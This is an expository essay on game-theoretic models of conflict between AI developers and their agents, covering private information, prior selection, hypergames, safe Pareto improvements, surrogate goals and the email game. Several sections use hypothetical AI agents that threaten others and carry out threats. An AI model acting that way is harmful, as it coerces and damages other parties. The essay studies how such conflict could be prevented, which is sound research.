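When q is 0.4, a cautious developer would like to tell its rival that it is cautious. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why that may not work between states. He argues that because war is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his example, two countries are dividing $100. If either chooses to fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. An explanation of war between rational states has to show why they didn't agree on any of these splits.

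Part of Fearon's answer is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Adding a little detail to his example shows how this leads to war. Suppose country A makes one demand, which country B can either accept or fight. A thinks there is a 25% chance that war would cost B only $5, in which case B would fight rather than take less than $45. A could demand $55, which B would certainly accept. If A demands $70, B accepts three times out of four and otherwise fights, so A gets an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30, or $60. A therefore does better to demand $70, which leads to war a quarter of the time. If A had known B's costs, it could have demanded the most B would accept.

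B can't prevent the war by announcing that it would lose little by fighting, because it would gain from saying so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making announcements, they leave the risk of war unchanged in any equilibrium where A doesn't choose randomly among demands. He finds the same problem in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

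Developers face the same problem, but they may have reason to look more cautious than they are, whereas a state in Fearon's model wants to look readier to fight than it is. In the example of restrained and aggressive agents, both types of developer do better against a restrained rival, and a cautious rival holds back only if it expects restraint. Competitive and cautious developers would therefore both claim to be cautious, and the rival would learn nothing from the claim. With Chicken payoffs, where a player yields if it expects the other to stand firm, both would claim to be tough.

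Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI developers. Fearon's states try to bargain and fail, whereas developers that choose their agents separately may not be bargaining at all. Two competitive developers would also race even if each knew everything about the other. Their problem is closer to Fearon's other main explanation for war, which is that states may be unable to commit to a settlement that one of them would later gain by breaking.

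Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, considers both private information and commitment problems plausible explanations for conflict involving very powerful AI systems. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over, because they could let a simulated war that both trusted decide who gets it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the first two explanations to states competing to build superintelligence, and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information. Fearon also allows that reputation can make cheap talk informative if the parties deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances, which might be true of developers that release one model after another.

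### The assumption moves to the prior

Harsanyi's method still requires common knowledge. The developers no longer need to know each other's aims, but they must have common knowledge of the two possible types (cautious and competitive), each type's payoffs, and the probability q of meeting a competitive developer. Harsanyi acknowledges that his substitute game would lack complete information if some players did not know the probability distribution.

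He also held that rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. Fearon adopts this doctrine, so he counts differing estimates as part of a fully rational explanation only if they come from private information. If two analysts read the same evidence differently because the problem is complicated, he attributes this to the limits of their reasoning. Fearon also notes Aumann's conclusion that two people's rationality and their differing estimates of how likely something is cannot both be common knowledge. On this view, two countries could not keep disagreeing about how dangerous an AI race was once their estimates and their rationality were common knowledge.

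Clifton doubts that AI agents will share a prior by default. He argues that several priors may be reasonable, especially for an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network, and that others' private information is particularly hard to learn about by observing them. Agents from different developers will therefore share a prior only if somebody arranges it. He calls this the *prior selection problem*, and developers also face it when they judge one another.

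Suppose two cautious developers disagree about q. Developer 1 puts it at 0.2 and developer 2 at 0.5, and each assumes that the other uses the same figure. Both expect cautious developers to hold back if that is an equilibrium. Developer 1 expects a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from aggression, so it holds back. Restraint by cautious developers is not an equilibrium when q is 0.5, so developer 2 expects aggression from every type. Restraint would then give it 0 and aggression 2, so it trains an aggressive agent. Developer 1 gets 0 and developer 2 gets 3. Each could have got 4 if both had put q at 0.2, and each would have got 2 if both had put it at 0.5, so developer 1 would have done better to share developer 2's estimate.

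The gap between the figures causes this harm because developer 1 doesn't know about it. Suppose instead that both developers know developer 1 has the worse reputation, with a 50% chance of being competitive compared with 20% for developer 2. Those figures can come from a common prior. Developer 1 would then foresee developer 2's aggression and match it, so each would get a payoff of 2.

Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, calls a game "consistent" if all the players' probabilities derive from one underlying distribution, and "inconsistent" if they don't. Selten's version of the game, with a separate player for each type, still works in the inconsistent case. But the analyst has to supply each player's probabilities separately and decide what the other players know about those probabilities.

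Players might also learn the true distribution from experience. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, write that common knowledge of the distribution "rarely holds in practical applications". In their model, players start with different priors and update them as they repeat the same game. Under suitable conditions, their strategies approach the equilibrium they would have reached had they known the true distribution. But the players see everyone's actual type after each round, whereas a developer does not reveal its aims by releasing a model. Tao and Xu also assume that each player's beliefs about the distribution are common knowledge, to avoid adding another hierarchy of beliefs.

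### A threat that ends badly for both sides

Clifton illustrates the prior selection problem with a threat by one AI agent against another. The threatener demands resources and says it will do something terrible if the target refuses. The target does not know whether the threatener can really commit to carrying out the threat or is bluffing. The outcome depends on how likely the target thinks a real commitment is, and on how likely the threatener believes the target thinks it is.

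Suppose that the target loses 4 if it gives in, 10 if it refuses and the threat is carried out, and nothing if it refuses and the threat was a bluff. If the target believes with probability p that the threatener is committed, it expects to lose 10p by refusing, so it gives in only if p is above 0.4. A threatener that can commit itself makes the threat only if it believes that the target's p is above 0.4.

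Now suppose the target's figure is 0.3 but the threatener believes it is 0.6. The threatener expects the target to compare an average loss of 6 from refusing with a loss of 4 from giving in, so it makes the threat and commits to it. But the target compares 3 with 4 and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This happens whenever the target's figure is below 0.4 and the threatener believes it is above 0.4. Underestimating the target's figure does not lead to this outcome, because the threatener then either makes no threat or makes one that succeeds.

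If the agents share a prior, and both know it, the threatener never has to carry out a threat. But the target would still rather share a prior of 0.3, at which it receives no threat, than 0.6, at which it hands over the resources. This gives the target a reason to lie if the agents choose a prior by averaging the probabilities they report. If both really held 0.6, the target could report 0.1, lowering the average to 0.35 and avoiding the threat.

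Clifton suggests that the principals could instead agree in advance on a formula that scores how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen. Both agents would then adopt the best-scoring probability. This requires less coordination than designing the agents jointly. However, a principal that expected its agent to receive threats would prefer a formula that favoured low probabilities, so the bargaining might start earlier, over the choice of formula.

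Each agent in the example knows how much the other would lose, but the disaster still happens. The example therefore supports modelling private information in general more than it supports the claim that aims are the main problem. Clifton says that private information often concerns utility functions and that he used commitment only because it was more intuitive here. The arithmetic would be the same if the target were unsure whether the threatener *wanted* to carry out its threats.

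### Beliefs about beliefs and different games

In the comments under Clifton's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to describing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria. He thought the real difficulty was that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. An agent with a well-specified probability distribution over possible partners would not have the problem, but he argued that two agents could not both have one. If A has beliefs about B, and B has beliefs about A, then A's beliefs include beliefs about A itself. Shah first called it impossible for both agents to have such a distribution, then revised this to "usually impossible".

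Michael Dennis replied that agents can avoid the regress by each assigning probabilities to a shared set of possible worlds, where each world specifies its own state and what is in every agent's memory. A's probabilities for these worlds then determine its beliefs about B's beliefs. Clifton agreed that game theorists avoid the regress by specifying a common prior, and added that this creates the prior selection problem. Dennis answered that his solution did not need a common prior. If agents agree on what is possible, their beliefs about each other's beliefs are well defined to any depth, even when their priors differ. A common prior just makes much of this hierarchy of beliefs unnecessary.

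The two cautious developers who disagreed about q illustrate his point. They agree that there are four possible combinations of types but give them different probabilities. To describe developer 1's mistake about its rival's figure, an analyst would also have to include each developer's figure for q in the description of each world. This makes the list of worlds longer, but not circular.

Shah also worried that thinking in terms of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that depend on optimal agents and won't work in practice. Clifton thought a major benefit of the formal approach was showing people who expect Bayesian reasoning to eliminate such problems that this one remains. Dennis's reply answers the logical objection but not Shah's practical one, because real developers may not agree on what is possible.

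Clifton notes that agents might even model their interaction as different games, and points to research on *hypergames*, which Peter Bennett began. *What is a hypergame*, by Brumley, describes a two-player hypergame as the game A believes they are playing combined with the game B believes they are playing. Each of these games can include that player's view of how the other sees the situation. Trencsenyi (2025) uses hypergames because players, "human or artificial", rarely understand their situation in quite the same way. They may disagree about who is playing and what moves are available, as well as the payoffs.

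Suppose two developers are cautious and each knows that the other is. Developer 1 believes that nobody else is in the game. Developer 2 has learned that a third developer is about to deploy an aggressive agent, and believes that a restrained agent would fare badly against it. Developer 1 therefore chooses a restrained agent, but developer 2 doesn't. Developer 1 is right about developer 2's aims, so no value of q can represent its mistake.

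Harsanyi could fit some disagreements of this sort into his own framework. If a player is unsure whether a rival has an option, the analyst can include the option in the game and make the player unsure whether its payoff is so low that the rival would never use it. This works only for options that the player has thought of. A developer that has never imagined an option in effect gives it zero probability, which a player reasoning from a common prior would never do if the option existed and the prior gave it a positive probability.

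Hypergames can represent such a blind spot, but the analyst has to describe each developer's full view of the situation, and the usual idea of equilibrium no longer applies. In the example with the third developer, each of the two cautious developers makes its best choice in the game it believes it is playing, but their choices together are not an equilibrium of either game.

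## The case for training choices that do not depend on known aims

Types, priors and hypergames all require an analyst to describe more of what each developer might want or believe. Other researchers look for rules, and ways of instructing agents, that would leave the parties better off across a wide range of aims and beliefs, so that nobody has to find out which ones the parties actually have.

### Rules that work whatever the players believe

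The economist Robert Wilson argued for this direction in 1987. He thought it reasonable for game theorists to treat the rules of a market as common knowledge, because traders can all know them. He objected to assuming that one trader's probabilities about another's preferences are also common knowledge, and he expected game theory to progress by repeatedly weakening such assumptions.

Some auctions need very little common knowledge. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 should bid 10, even if they know nothing about the other bidders. Bidding less could only make them miss a chance to buy the item for less than 10, and bidding more could only make them pay more than 10.

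*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) applies Wilson's idea to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which a planner chooses rules to bring about a desired outcome. It compares two standards. *Bayesian* implementation requires that following the planner's scheme be best on average for each player, given that player's beliefs about the others. *Ex post* implementation requires that following it be best even for a player who learns everyone else's type, as long as the others follow it too.

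Bergemann and Morris ask when a planner who can achieve a result in the Bayesian sense under every possible set of beliefs can also achieve it in the ex post sense. The planner can do so if they want one definite outcome for each combination of types, or if money simply adds to the players' payoffs and the planner can set payments without restriction. If the payments have to balance, the planner may be able to achieve the result in the Bayesian sense but not in the ex post sense.

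In the example of restrained and aggressive agents, suppose an authority can fine any developer that trains an aggressive agent. Aggression gains a developer at most 2, whether it is cautious or competitive, so a fine slightly above 2 makes restraint its best choice whatever it believes about its rival. An authority that knew both developers were competitive could make mutual restraint an equilibrium with a fine of 1.5. But mutual aggression would remain an equilibrium, since each developer would get 0.5 from it and 0 if it alone chose restraint.

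With the larger fine, the authority does not need to know either developer's type or beliefs, but it still has to know the most that any type could gain. It loses the option of a lighter penalty where one would be enough. It also needs the power to detect and punish aggression, which competing developers may not have given anyone.

Without such an authority, a developer could choose the agent with the best worst-case payoff against any possible rival. A restrained agent guarantees the developer at least 0, and an aggressive one guarantees at least 2. A developer using this rule would train an aggressive agent, and two such developers would race.

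### Improving on whatever the agents would have done

A less pessimistic approach compares a new arrangement with what would have happened otherwise, rather than with the worst case. This is hard if nobody can predict what would have happened. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who decides whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better option for them depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, the person choosing can tell that one will turn out better than the other without predicting how people will play either.

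*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses this idea to design instructions for agents. A *Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off and usually leaves somebody better off. A change of instructions is a *safe* Pareto improvement if it is certain to be a Pareto improvement no matter how the agents would have played the original game.

In one example, two countries want the same stretch of desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. By default, each commission raises an army and then either demands the desert or yields it. If both demand it, the countries go to war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to make any demand by sending only the country's leader. If both leaders then demanded the desert, the result would be a harmless standoff instead of a war. The countries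 would also tell the commissions to treat this standoff as if it were as bad as war.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions pursue under the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain as they would have. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If they would always have fought, it rises from −3 to 1. If they would never have fought, nothing changes.

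This argument assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that removing such options does not affect their play. It also assumes that agents play *isomorphic* games in the same way, meaning games that differ only in the names of the options and in the scale and starting point of each player's utilities. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, because otherwise its rival could send an army against it while it is unarmed.

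Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why the players might not simply agree on an outcome. In Chicken, a player who thinks the other will yield would expect to do worse by agreeing to toss a coin over who yields, even though the toss looks fair. Players also have reason to pretend they are confident that the other will yield.

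They show that payments can help. In one version of Chicken, both players get −9 if neither yields and 3 if both do. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to play a substitute game that moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. Some of the money comes from an option that player 2 would never choose unprompted, because it gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. When player 1 stands firm and player 2 yields in the substitute game, player 2 takes that option and player 1 pays 3 in return, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Whatever the outcome of the original game would have been, the change leaves neither player worse off and at least one better off.

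### Surrogate goals and private costs

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. A principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, hoping that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published the idea in 2017.

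Suppose carrying out a threat would lower a principal's utility by 10 and the threatener's by 1. The principal trains its agent to care about a worthless file and to respond to a threat to delete the file exactly as it would to the original threat. If deleting the file would lower the threatener's utility by 0.99, the threatener does slightly better by threatening the file. The agent gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener deletes the file, the principal loses nothing.

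This works because everyone knows how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the principal then needs to make the surrogate only infinitesimally more attractive to threaten than the original target. If the threatener has private information about its losses, it may still prefer the original target. The principal can guard against this by making the threatener lose much less from attacking the surrogate, but the threatener can then demand more.

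Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, puts numbers on this tradeoff. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows them, and it threatens the surrogate if θ_S is larger. If T is the harm from an attack on the original goal and p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the principal's expected gain from adopting the surrogate is

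p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

To find the loss, Baumann supposes that the two sides divide the stakes by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Each unit by which θ_S exceeds θ_O then raises the threatener's share by α/2, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. The expected loss is

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2.

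In Baumann's example, both payoffs are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The mean of θ_O is 0 and the mean of θ_S is μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate more tempting. With T = 10, p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, his formulas give these results.

| μ | Chance that the threatener targets the surrogate | Expected gain | Expected bargaining loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
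| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The best μ is about 1.2, which gives a net benefit of 0.46. If the principal knew the threatener's payoffs, it could set θ_S 0.01 above θ_O, which would attract every threat and give a net benefit of almost exactly 1. Private information therefore removes more than half the value of the surrogate in this case. If T were 2 instead of 10, the loss would exceed the gain in every row of the table.

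The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about each goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models the threatener's estimates of each goal's vulnerability with lognormal distributions, and assumes that the degree of uncertainty is common knowledge. Suppose the logarithm of the estimate has a variance of 0.1 for the original goal and 2 for the surrogate, which is newer and less familiar. If the threatener's utility is proportional to vulnerability x, it targets the surrogate when the surrogate's median vulnerability is more than about 0.39 times the original goal's. If its utility is 1 − 1/x, which gives it a large loss from threatening a nearly invulnerable target, the surrogate's median must be more than about 2.6 times the original's. To design the surrogate, the principal therefore needs to know the threatener's attitude to risk, which is part of its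 utility function.

The surrogate goal also has to be credible. Baumann notes that outsiders usually infer what an agent cares about from what it puts effort into. Threateners would have little reason to believe an agent cared about the file if it put no effort into protecting it, but putting in a lot would waste its principal's resources. He suggests that developers might avoid this problem if they could make an AI system's goals transparent to everyone.

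### Whether each side would agree

A principal might reject an improvement that would benefit everyone because it fears that its willingness to compromise will invite tougher demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when principals that maximise expected utility would each still choose such an improvement. In their model, the principals' agents are programs that can read each other's code, and each has a default way of playing. The programs switch to a better outcome if their defaults clash, both are willing to renegotiate, and both propose the same outcome.

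In one of their examples, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, no meeting takes place and both principals get 0, but if both assistants are willing to fall back on the third slot, each principal gets 1.

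DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to its program, whatever the default, if the principal is certain that the other side won't punish it for doing so. "Not punishing" means that whenever renegotiation fails, the other program responds as it would have to the default alone. The result holds even if the principals' beliefs about each other's programs differ or are wrong.

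Several improvements may be possible, and the two sides may prefer different ones. In the desert example, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an extra option under which country 1 gets the desert peacefully if both sides make a demand. Country 1 would prefer instructions that used this option, while country 2 would prefer the original ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever improvement the other insists on, since either would prevent the war.

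DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the set the other program names. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each principal is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both of them a minimum payoff. Each principal's minimum is its payoff from the *efficient* outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example the minimum is 1, so neither principal does worse than if it had given in completely. In general, no higher payoff can be guaranteed, because the players may still fail to agree on anything better.

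The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, treats several of these assumptions as unsettled in its 2026 research agenda. One is that both sides commit simultaneously. The agenda reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but says the work needs checking.

The assumption about punishment is also open to doubt. A party might demand more from a counterpart that uses such improvements than from one that doesn't. One published algorithm offers its fallback even to a counterpart that bargains harder, which invites exploitation. Each agent must also be able to verify how the other would have acted in circumstances that never arose.

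### What the designs still need to know

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume complete information about payoffs. They expect that others could extend the method to private information by using programs that disclose it conditionally, but they do not do so. But their guaranteed minimum does not require full knowledge of the utility functions. If the agents choose among definite outcomes rather than lotteries, they can find the minimum from each principal's ordering of those outcomes.

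In the desert example, each country's ranking of the outcomes is enough to show that both prefer a harmless standoff to war. But the commissions will bargain as before only if the new instructions preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between each country's payoffs. Suppose country 2 claims that war would cost it only 1, and its commission's instructions use −1 instead of −3. The commission will then make a demand whenever it puts the chance of a rival demand below one half, whereas by default it would do so only below one quarter.

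Country 2 has a reason to make this false claim. Under the new instructions, a standoff gives it 1, so it would like its commission to make a demand whatever country 1 does. But if country 2 would have yielded by default while country 1 demanded the desert, country 2's demand now leaves country 1 with 1 instead of 2, so the change of instructions is no longer safe for country 1. The countries could avoid stating any figures by telling their commissions to treat a standoff as they would have treated war, but each would have to trust that the other had done so.

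Vojtech Kovarik raised a broader form of this objection. Even a principal that reports its aims honestly has an incentive to change its other decisions once it knows that conflict will be harmless. For example, it might train a more stubborn agent. A rival that foresaw this could refuse to take part or go back to threatening the original goal. Kovarik expects the problem to be worst where many people and institutions repeatedly deploy agents, because those with tougher agents would outcompete the rest.

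Oesterheld accepts that the problem is important but thinks some arrangements avoid it. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before making any other commitments will make all its later decisions as if the surrogate mattered. He also imagines two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them and sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to the modified payoffs. A client could beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have no reason to listen. Oesterheld concedes that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. An AI developer's training choice is equivalent to hiring the lawyer, so the contract does not avoid the problem unless the developer has fixed its agent's bargaining style beforehand.

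The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out how strict this condition should be. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a contested resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. This meets one standard, since the counterpart loses nothing by taking part, but fails a stricter one because the expectation of a safe outcome raised the agent's demand. The higher demand makes a real conflict more likely if the counterpart refuses.

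Uncertainty about aims can also change whether an agreement benefits both developers. In the example of restrained and aggressive agents, suppose that two developers could bind themselves to mutual restraint. If they know each other's aims and at least one is competitive, both would be aggressive without the agreement and get 2 each, whereas with it they get 4 each. But if aims are private and each developer has a 20% chance of being competitive, the agreement would raise a cautious developer's average payoff from 3.2 to 4 and lower a competitive one's from 4.4 to 4. The competitive developer does better without the agreement because cautious rivals hold back. It might still sign if refusing would reveal that it was competitive.

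## How much developers must know for the predictions to hold

Common knowledge of developers' aims matters only if a model's predictions would change without it. Players' choices can form an equilibrium even when the players know much less. But mutual restraint between two cautious developers is fragile, and under some conditions even a very small doubt about a rival's aims makes it impossible.

### What players must know to be in equilibrium

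Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Each player is then making its best reply to the others' choices, which is all the definition requires. No player has to know the others' payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

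Most of Aumann and Brandenburger's paper deals with *conjectures*, the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' choices. These matter here because a developer rarely knows what its rival will do. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the two payoff functions, each other's conjectures, and that both are rational. A player is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and it knows something if it assigns it probability 1.

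The case of two cautious developers illustrates the proof. Suppose developer 2 thinks developer 1 is 90% likely to hold back. Developer 2 then gives both choices some probability, and because it knows developer 1 is rational, both must be best replies to developer 1's conjecture. A cautious developer is indifferent only when it is exactly two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back, so that must be developer 1's conjecture. But developer 1 then also gives both choices some probability, so by the same reasoning developer 2's confidence must be two-thirds, not 90%. The only consistent conjectures are the three equilibria of the running example, in which both developers are certain of restraint, certain of aggression, or two-thirds confident of restraint.

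The theorem fails if the players do not know each other's payoffs. Suppose developer 1 wrongly believes that developer 2 is competitive, while developer 2 wrongly believes that restraint is developer 1's best choice whatever happens. Developer 1 expects aggression and trains an aggressive agent, while developer 2 expects restraint and holds back. Their choices are not an equilibrium of the actual game, even if each knows what the other expects and that the other is rational.

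The theorem does not, however, require common knowledge of the payoffs. In the earlier example, two cautious developers know each other's aims, but each believes that the other mistakes it for a competitive developer. Each expects the other to be aggressive and knows that the other expects the same of it, so the theorem applies, and mutual aggression is an equilibrium. An analyst who predicted only that the two would play *some* equilibrium would have been right, even though their aims were not common knowledge.

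In 1987 Aumann wrote that the assumption of common knowledge underlies all of game theory and that a model without it is not fully specified. He and Brandenburger, who had also published this view, later withdrew it. They use a formal description of the players' possible beliefs that is itself common knowledge, but they regard it as a language for discussing the situation, not as a fact the players must share.

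With three or more players, the players must still know each other's payoffs and rationality, but they must also have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger use an example to show why it isn't enough for everyone to know everyone's conjectures. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match while Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can bet on a match, which pays him 3 if they match and nothing if they don't, or take a safe payoff of 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt takes the safe payoff.

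But Rowena and Colin share some information that Matt lacks, so Matt can have evidence that makes a match 75% likely even though Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to make either choice. Matt takes the bet because it is then worth 2.25 to him. The three players are not in equilibrium, even though they have a common prior, know each other's conjectures, and have common knowledge of the game and of their rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger can extend the example so that the players know each other's conjectures to any finite number of levels. Since several companies are developing advanced AI, an analyst who wants to justify equilibrium in this way needs the stricter requirements.

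Aumann and Brandenburger require only that players know each other to be rational, but Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, shows that in games of complete information their conditions imply common knowledge of rationality. This is easiest to see when the conjectures are also common knowledge. Everyone can then use the same table of payoffs to check that each choice anyone expects is a best reply, and everyone knows that the others can check it too. An analyst who starts from complete information, as Clifton does in the learning game, therefore assumes more about the players' reasoning than the theorem seems to require.

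Knowing a rival's conjecture may also be harder than knowing its aims. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They warn against making too much of the example, which depends on a large population of similar customers. There are no such statistics about companies choosing how to train a powerful AI system for the first time. An observer could in principle find out a player's conjectures by offering bets on what the rival will do, but *Epistemic game theory* points out that the bets change the game and may change what the players expect.

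### Predictions that do not need known conjectures

Even when the players' conjectures are not known, an analyst can work out which choices are *rationalizable*. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' choices, where those choices are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on. To find these choices, the analyst deletes every choice that is never a best reply, then every choice that is never a best reply to what remains, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. If the payoffs are common knowledge, the remaining choices are those that players can make when they are rational and commonly believe each other to be rational. In *epistemic game theory*, this common belief serves as a useful benchmark, like perfect competition in economics, and not as an accurate description of people.

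The method gives the same answer as equilibrium for any pair that includes a competitive developer. The analyst first deletes restraint for the competitive developer, then for a cautious rival. The second deletion requires only that the cautious rival know the other developer is competitive and rational.

Two cautious developers each do best by matching the other's choice, so the analyst can't eliminate any strategy for either of them. Even with complete information and common belief in rationality, one may hold back while the other is aggressive. To rule out that outcome, the analyst needs a further assumption that aligns the developers' expectations.

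When players take turns, longer games can require more levels of knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two farmers could help each other with the harvest, but the one who would help first refuses because she foresees that the other will not return the favour. To foresee this, she needs to know only the payoffs, that he knows them, and that he is rational. In a four-move game with a similar structure, the same kind of prediction requires third-order mutual knowledge of the game and second-order mutual knowledge of rationality, and the player who moves first must know even more.

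Players can also reach an equilibrium by learning, without knowing each other's payoffs. Suppose two cautious developers play many rounds, and each responds to how often the other has held back so far. If both have held back in at least two-thirds of rounds, they will continue to do so, but if both started out aggressive, they will stay that way.

This is hard to apply to the learning game, in which principals deploy their agents once and for all. Real developers release one model after another, so they build up a record. But the record comes from weaker systems, and a developer that held back when a lead was worth little may not when it is worth much more. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* expresses dissatisfaction with attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know, partly because of doubts about the common prior. If neither knowledge nor learning ensures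 that developers are in equilibrium, a prediction about two cautious developers depends on something else leading them to expect the same thing, such as an agreement or a shared habit.

### How a small doubt can spread

Suppose two cautious developers expect each other to hold back but are not quite certain of each other's aims. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that such doubt can matter a great deal. In its example, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. Even after exchanging many confirmations, they may act very differently from players who have common knowledge of the game.

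A variant of the running example shows how this happens. Everyone knows that developer B is cautious. Developer A is competitive with probability 0.1 and cautious otherwise, and only A knows which. If A is cautious, its computer sends B a message saying so. B's computer automatically confirms any message it receives, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses its agent.

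The probability that the computers send exactly n messages in total is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. They send none if A is competitive, which has probability 0.1. They send one if A is cautious but its message is lost, which has probability 0.09. They send two with probability 0.081, and so on.

Suppose B has received no message. Either A is competitive (probability 0.1) or A's message was lost (probability 0.09), so B puts the chance that A is competitive at 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. A competitive A will certainly be aggressive, and a cautious developer does better with aggression whenever the chance of facing it is more than one third. So B trains an aggressive agent. Restraint would give B about 1.9 on average at best, compared with about 2.5 from aggression.

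Suppose A is cautious and has sent one message but received no confirmation. Either its message was lost, or the message arrived and B's confirmation was lost. The relative probabilities are 0.09 and 0.081, so A puts the chance that B received nothing at 0.09/0.171, which is again about 0.53. B will train an aggressive agent if it received nothing, so at these odds A trains one too, even though A is cautious and knows that B is.

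The same reasoning applies at the next stage. If B has received one message and sent one confirmation, it knows that A is cautious. But it puts the probability that its confirmation was lost at about 0.53, and in that case A will be aggressive for the reason just given, so B is aggressive too. The argument repeats at every later stage. After twenty messages, both developers know that both are cautious, each knows that the other knows this, and so on for many levels. Both still train aggressive agents, because no other choice is part of an equilibrium.

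If the computers sent no messages, restraint would be possible. B would put the chance that A is competitive at 0.1. If a cautious A held back, B would expect 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from aggression, so B would hold back. A cautious A, expecting this, would get 4 from restraint and 3 from aggression. The table shows the equilibrium with the most restraint as communication increases.

| Messages allowed | Chance that both hold back | Cautious A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
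|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4 | 3.6 |
| A's message only | 81% | 3.6 | 3.71 |
| A's message and one confirmation | 73% | 3.71 | 3.30 |
| Unlimited confirmations | 0% | 2 | 2 |

A single message helps B, because B no longer holds back against a competitive rival. Restraint also survives a fixed number of confirmations, because whoever sends the last permitted message is 90% sure that it arrived. Restraint disappears only when there is no limit on the number of confirmations and every developer has to worry that the latest message failed.

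More reliable messages would not help. If each message is lost with probability ε, a developer still waiting for a confirmation puts the chance that its own last message failed at 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half. Less reliable messages could help. If more than about 22% of them were lost, B would think silence was most likely an accident and would put the chance that A is competitive below one third. B could then hold back even without hearing from A, so the chain would never start.

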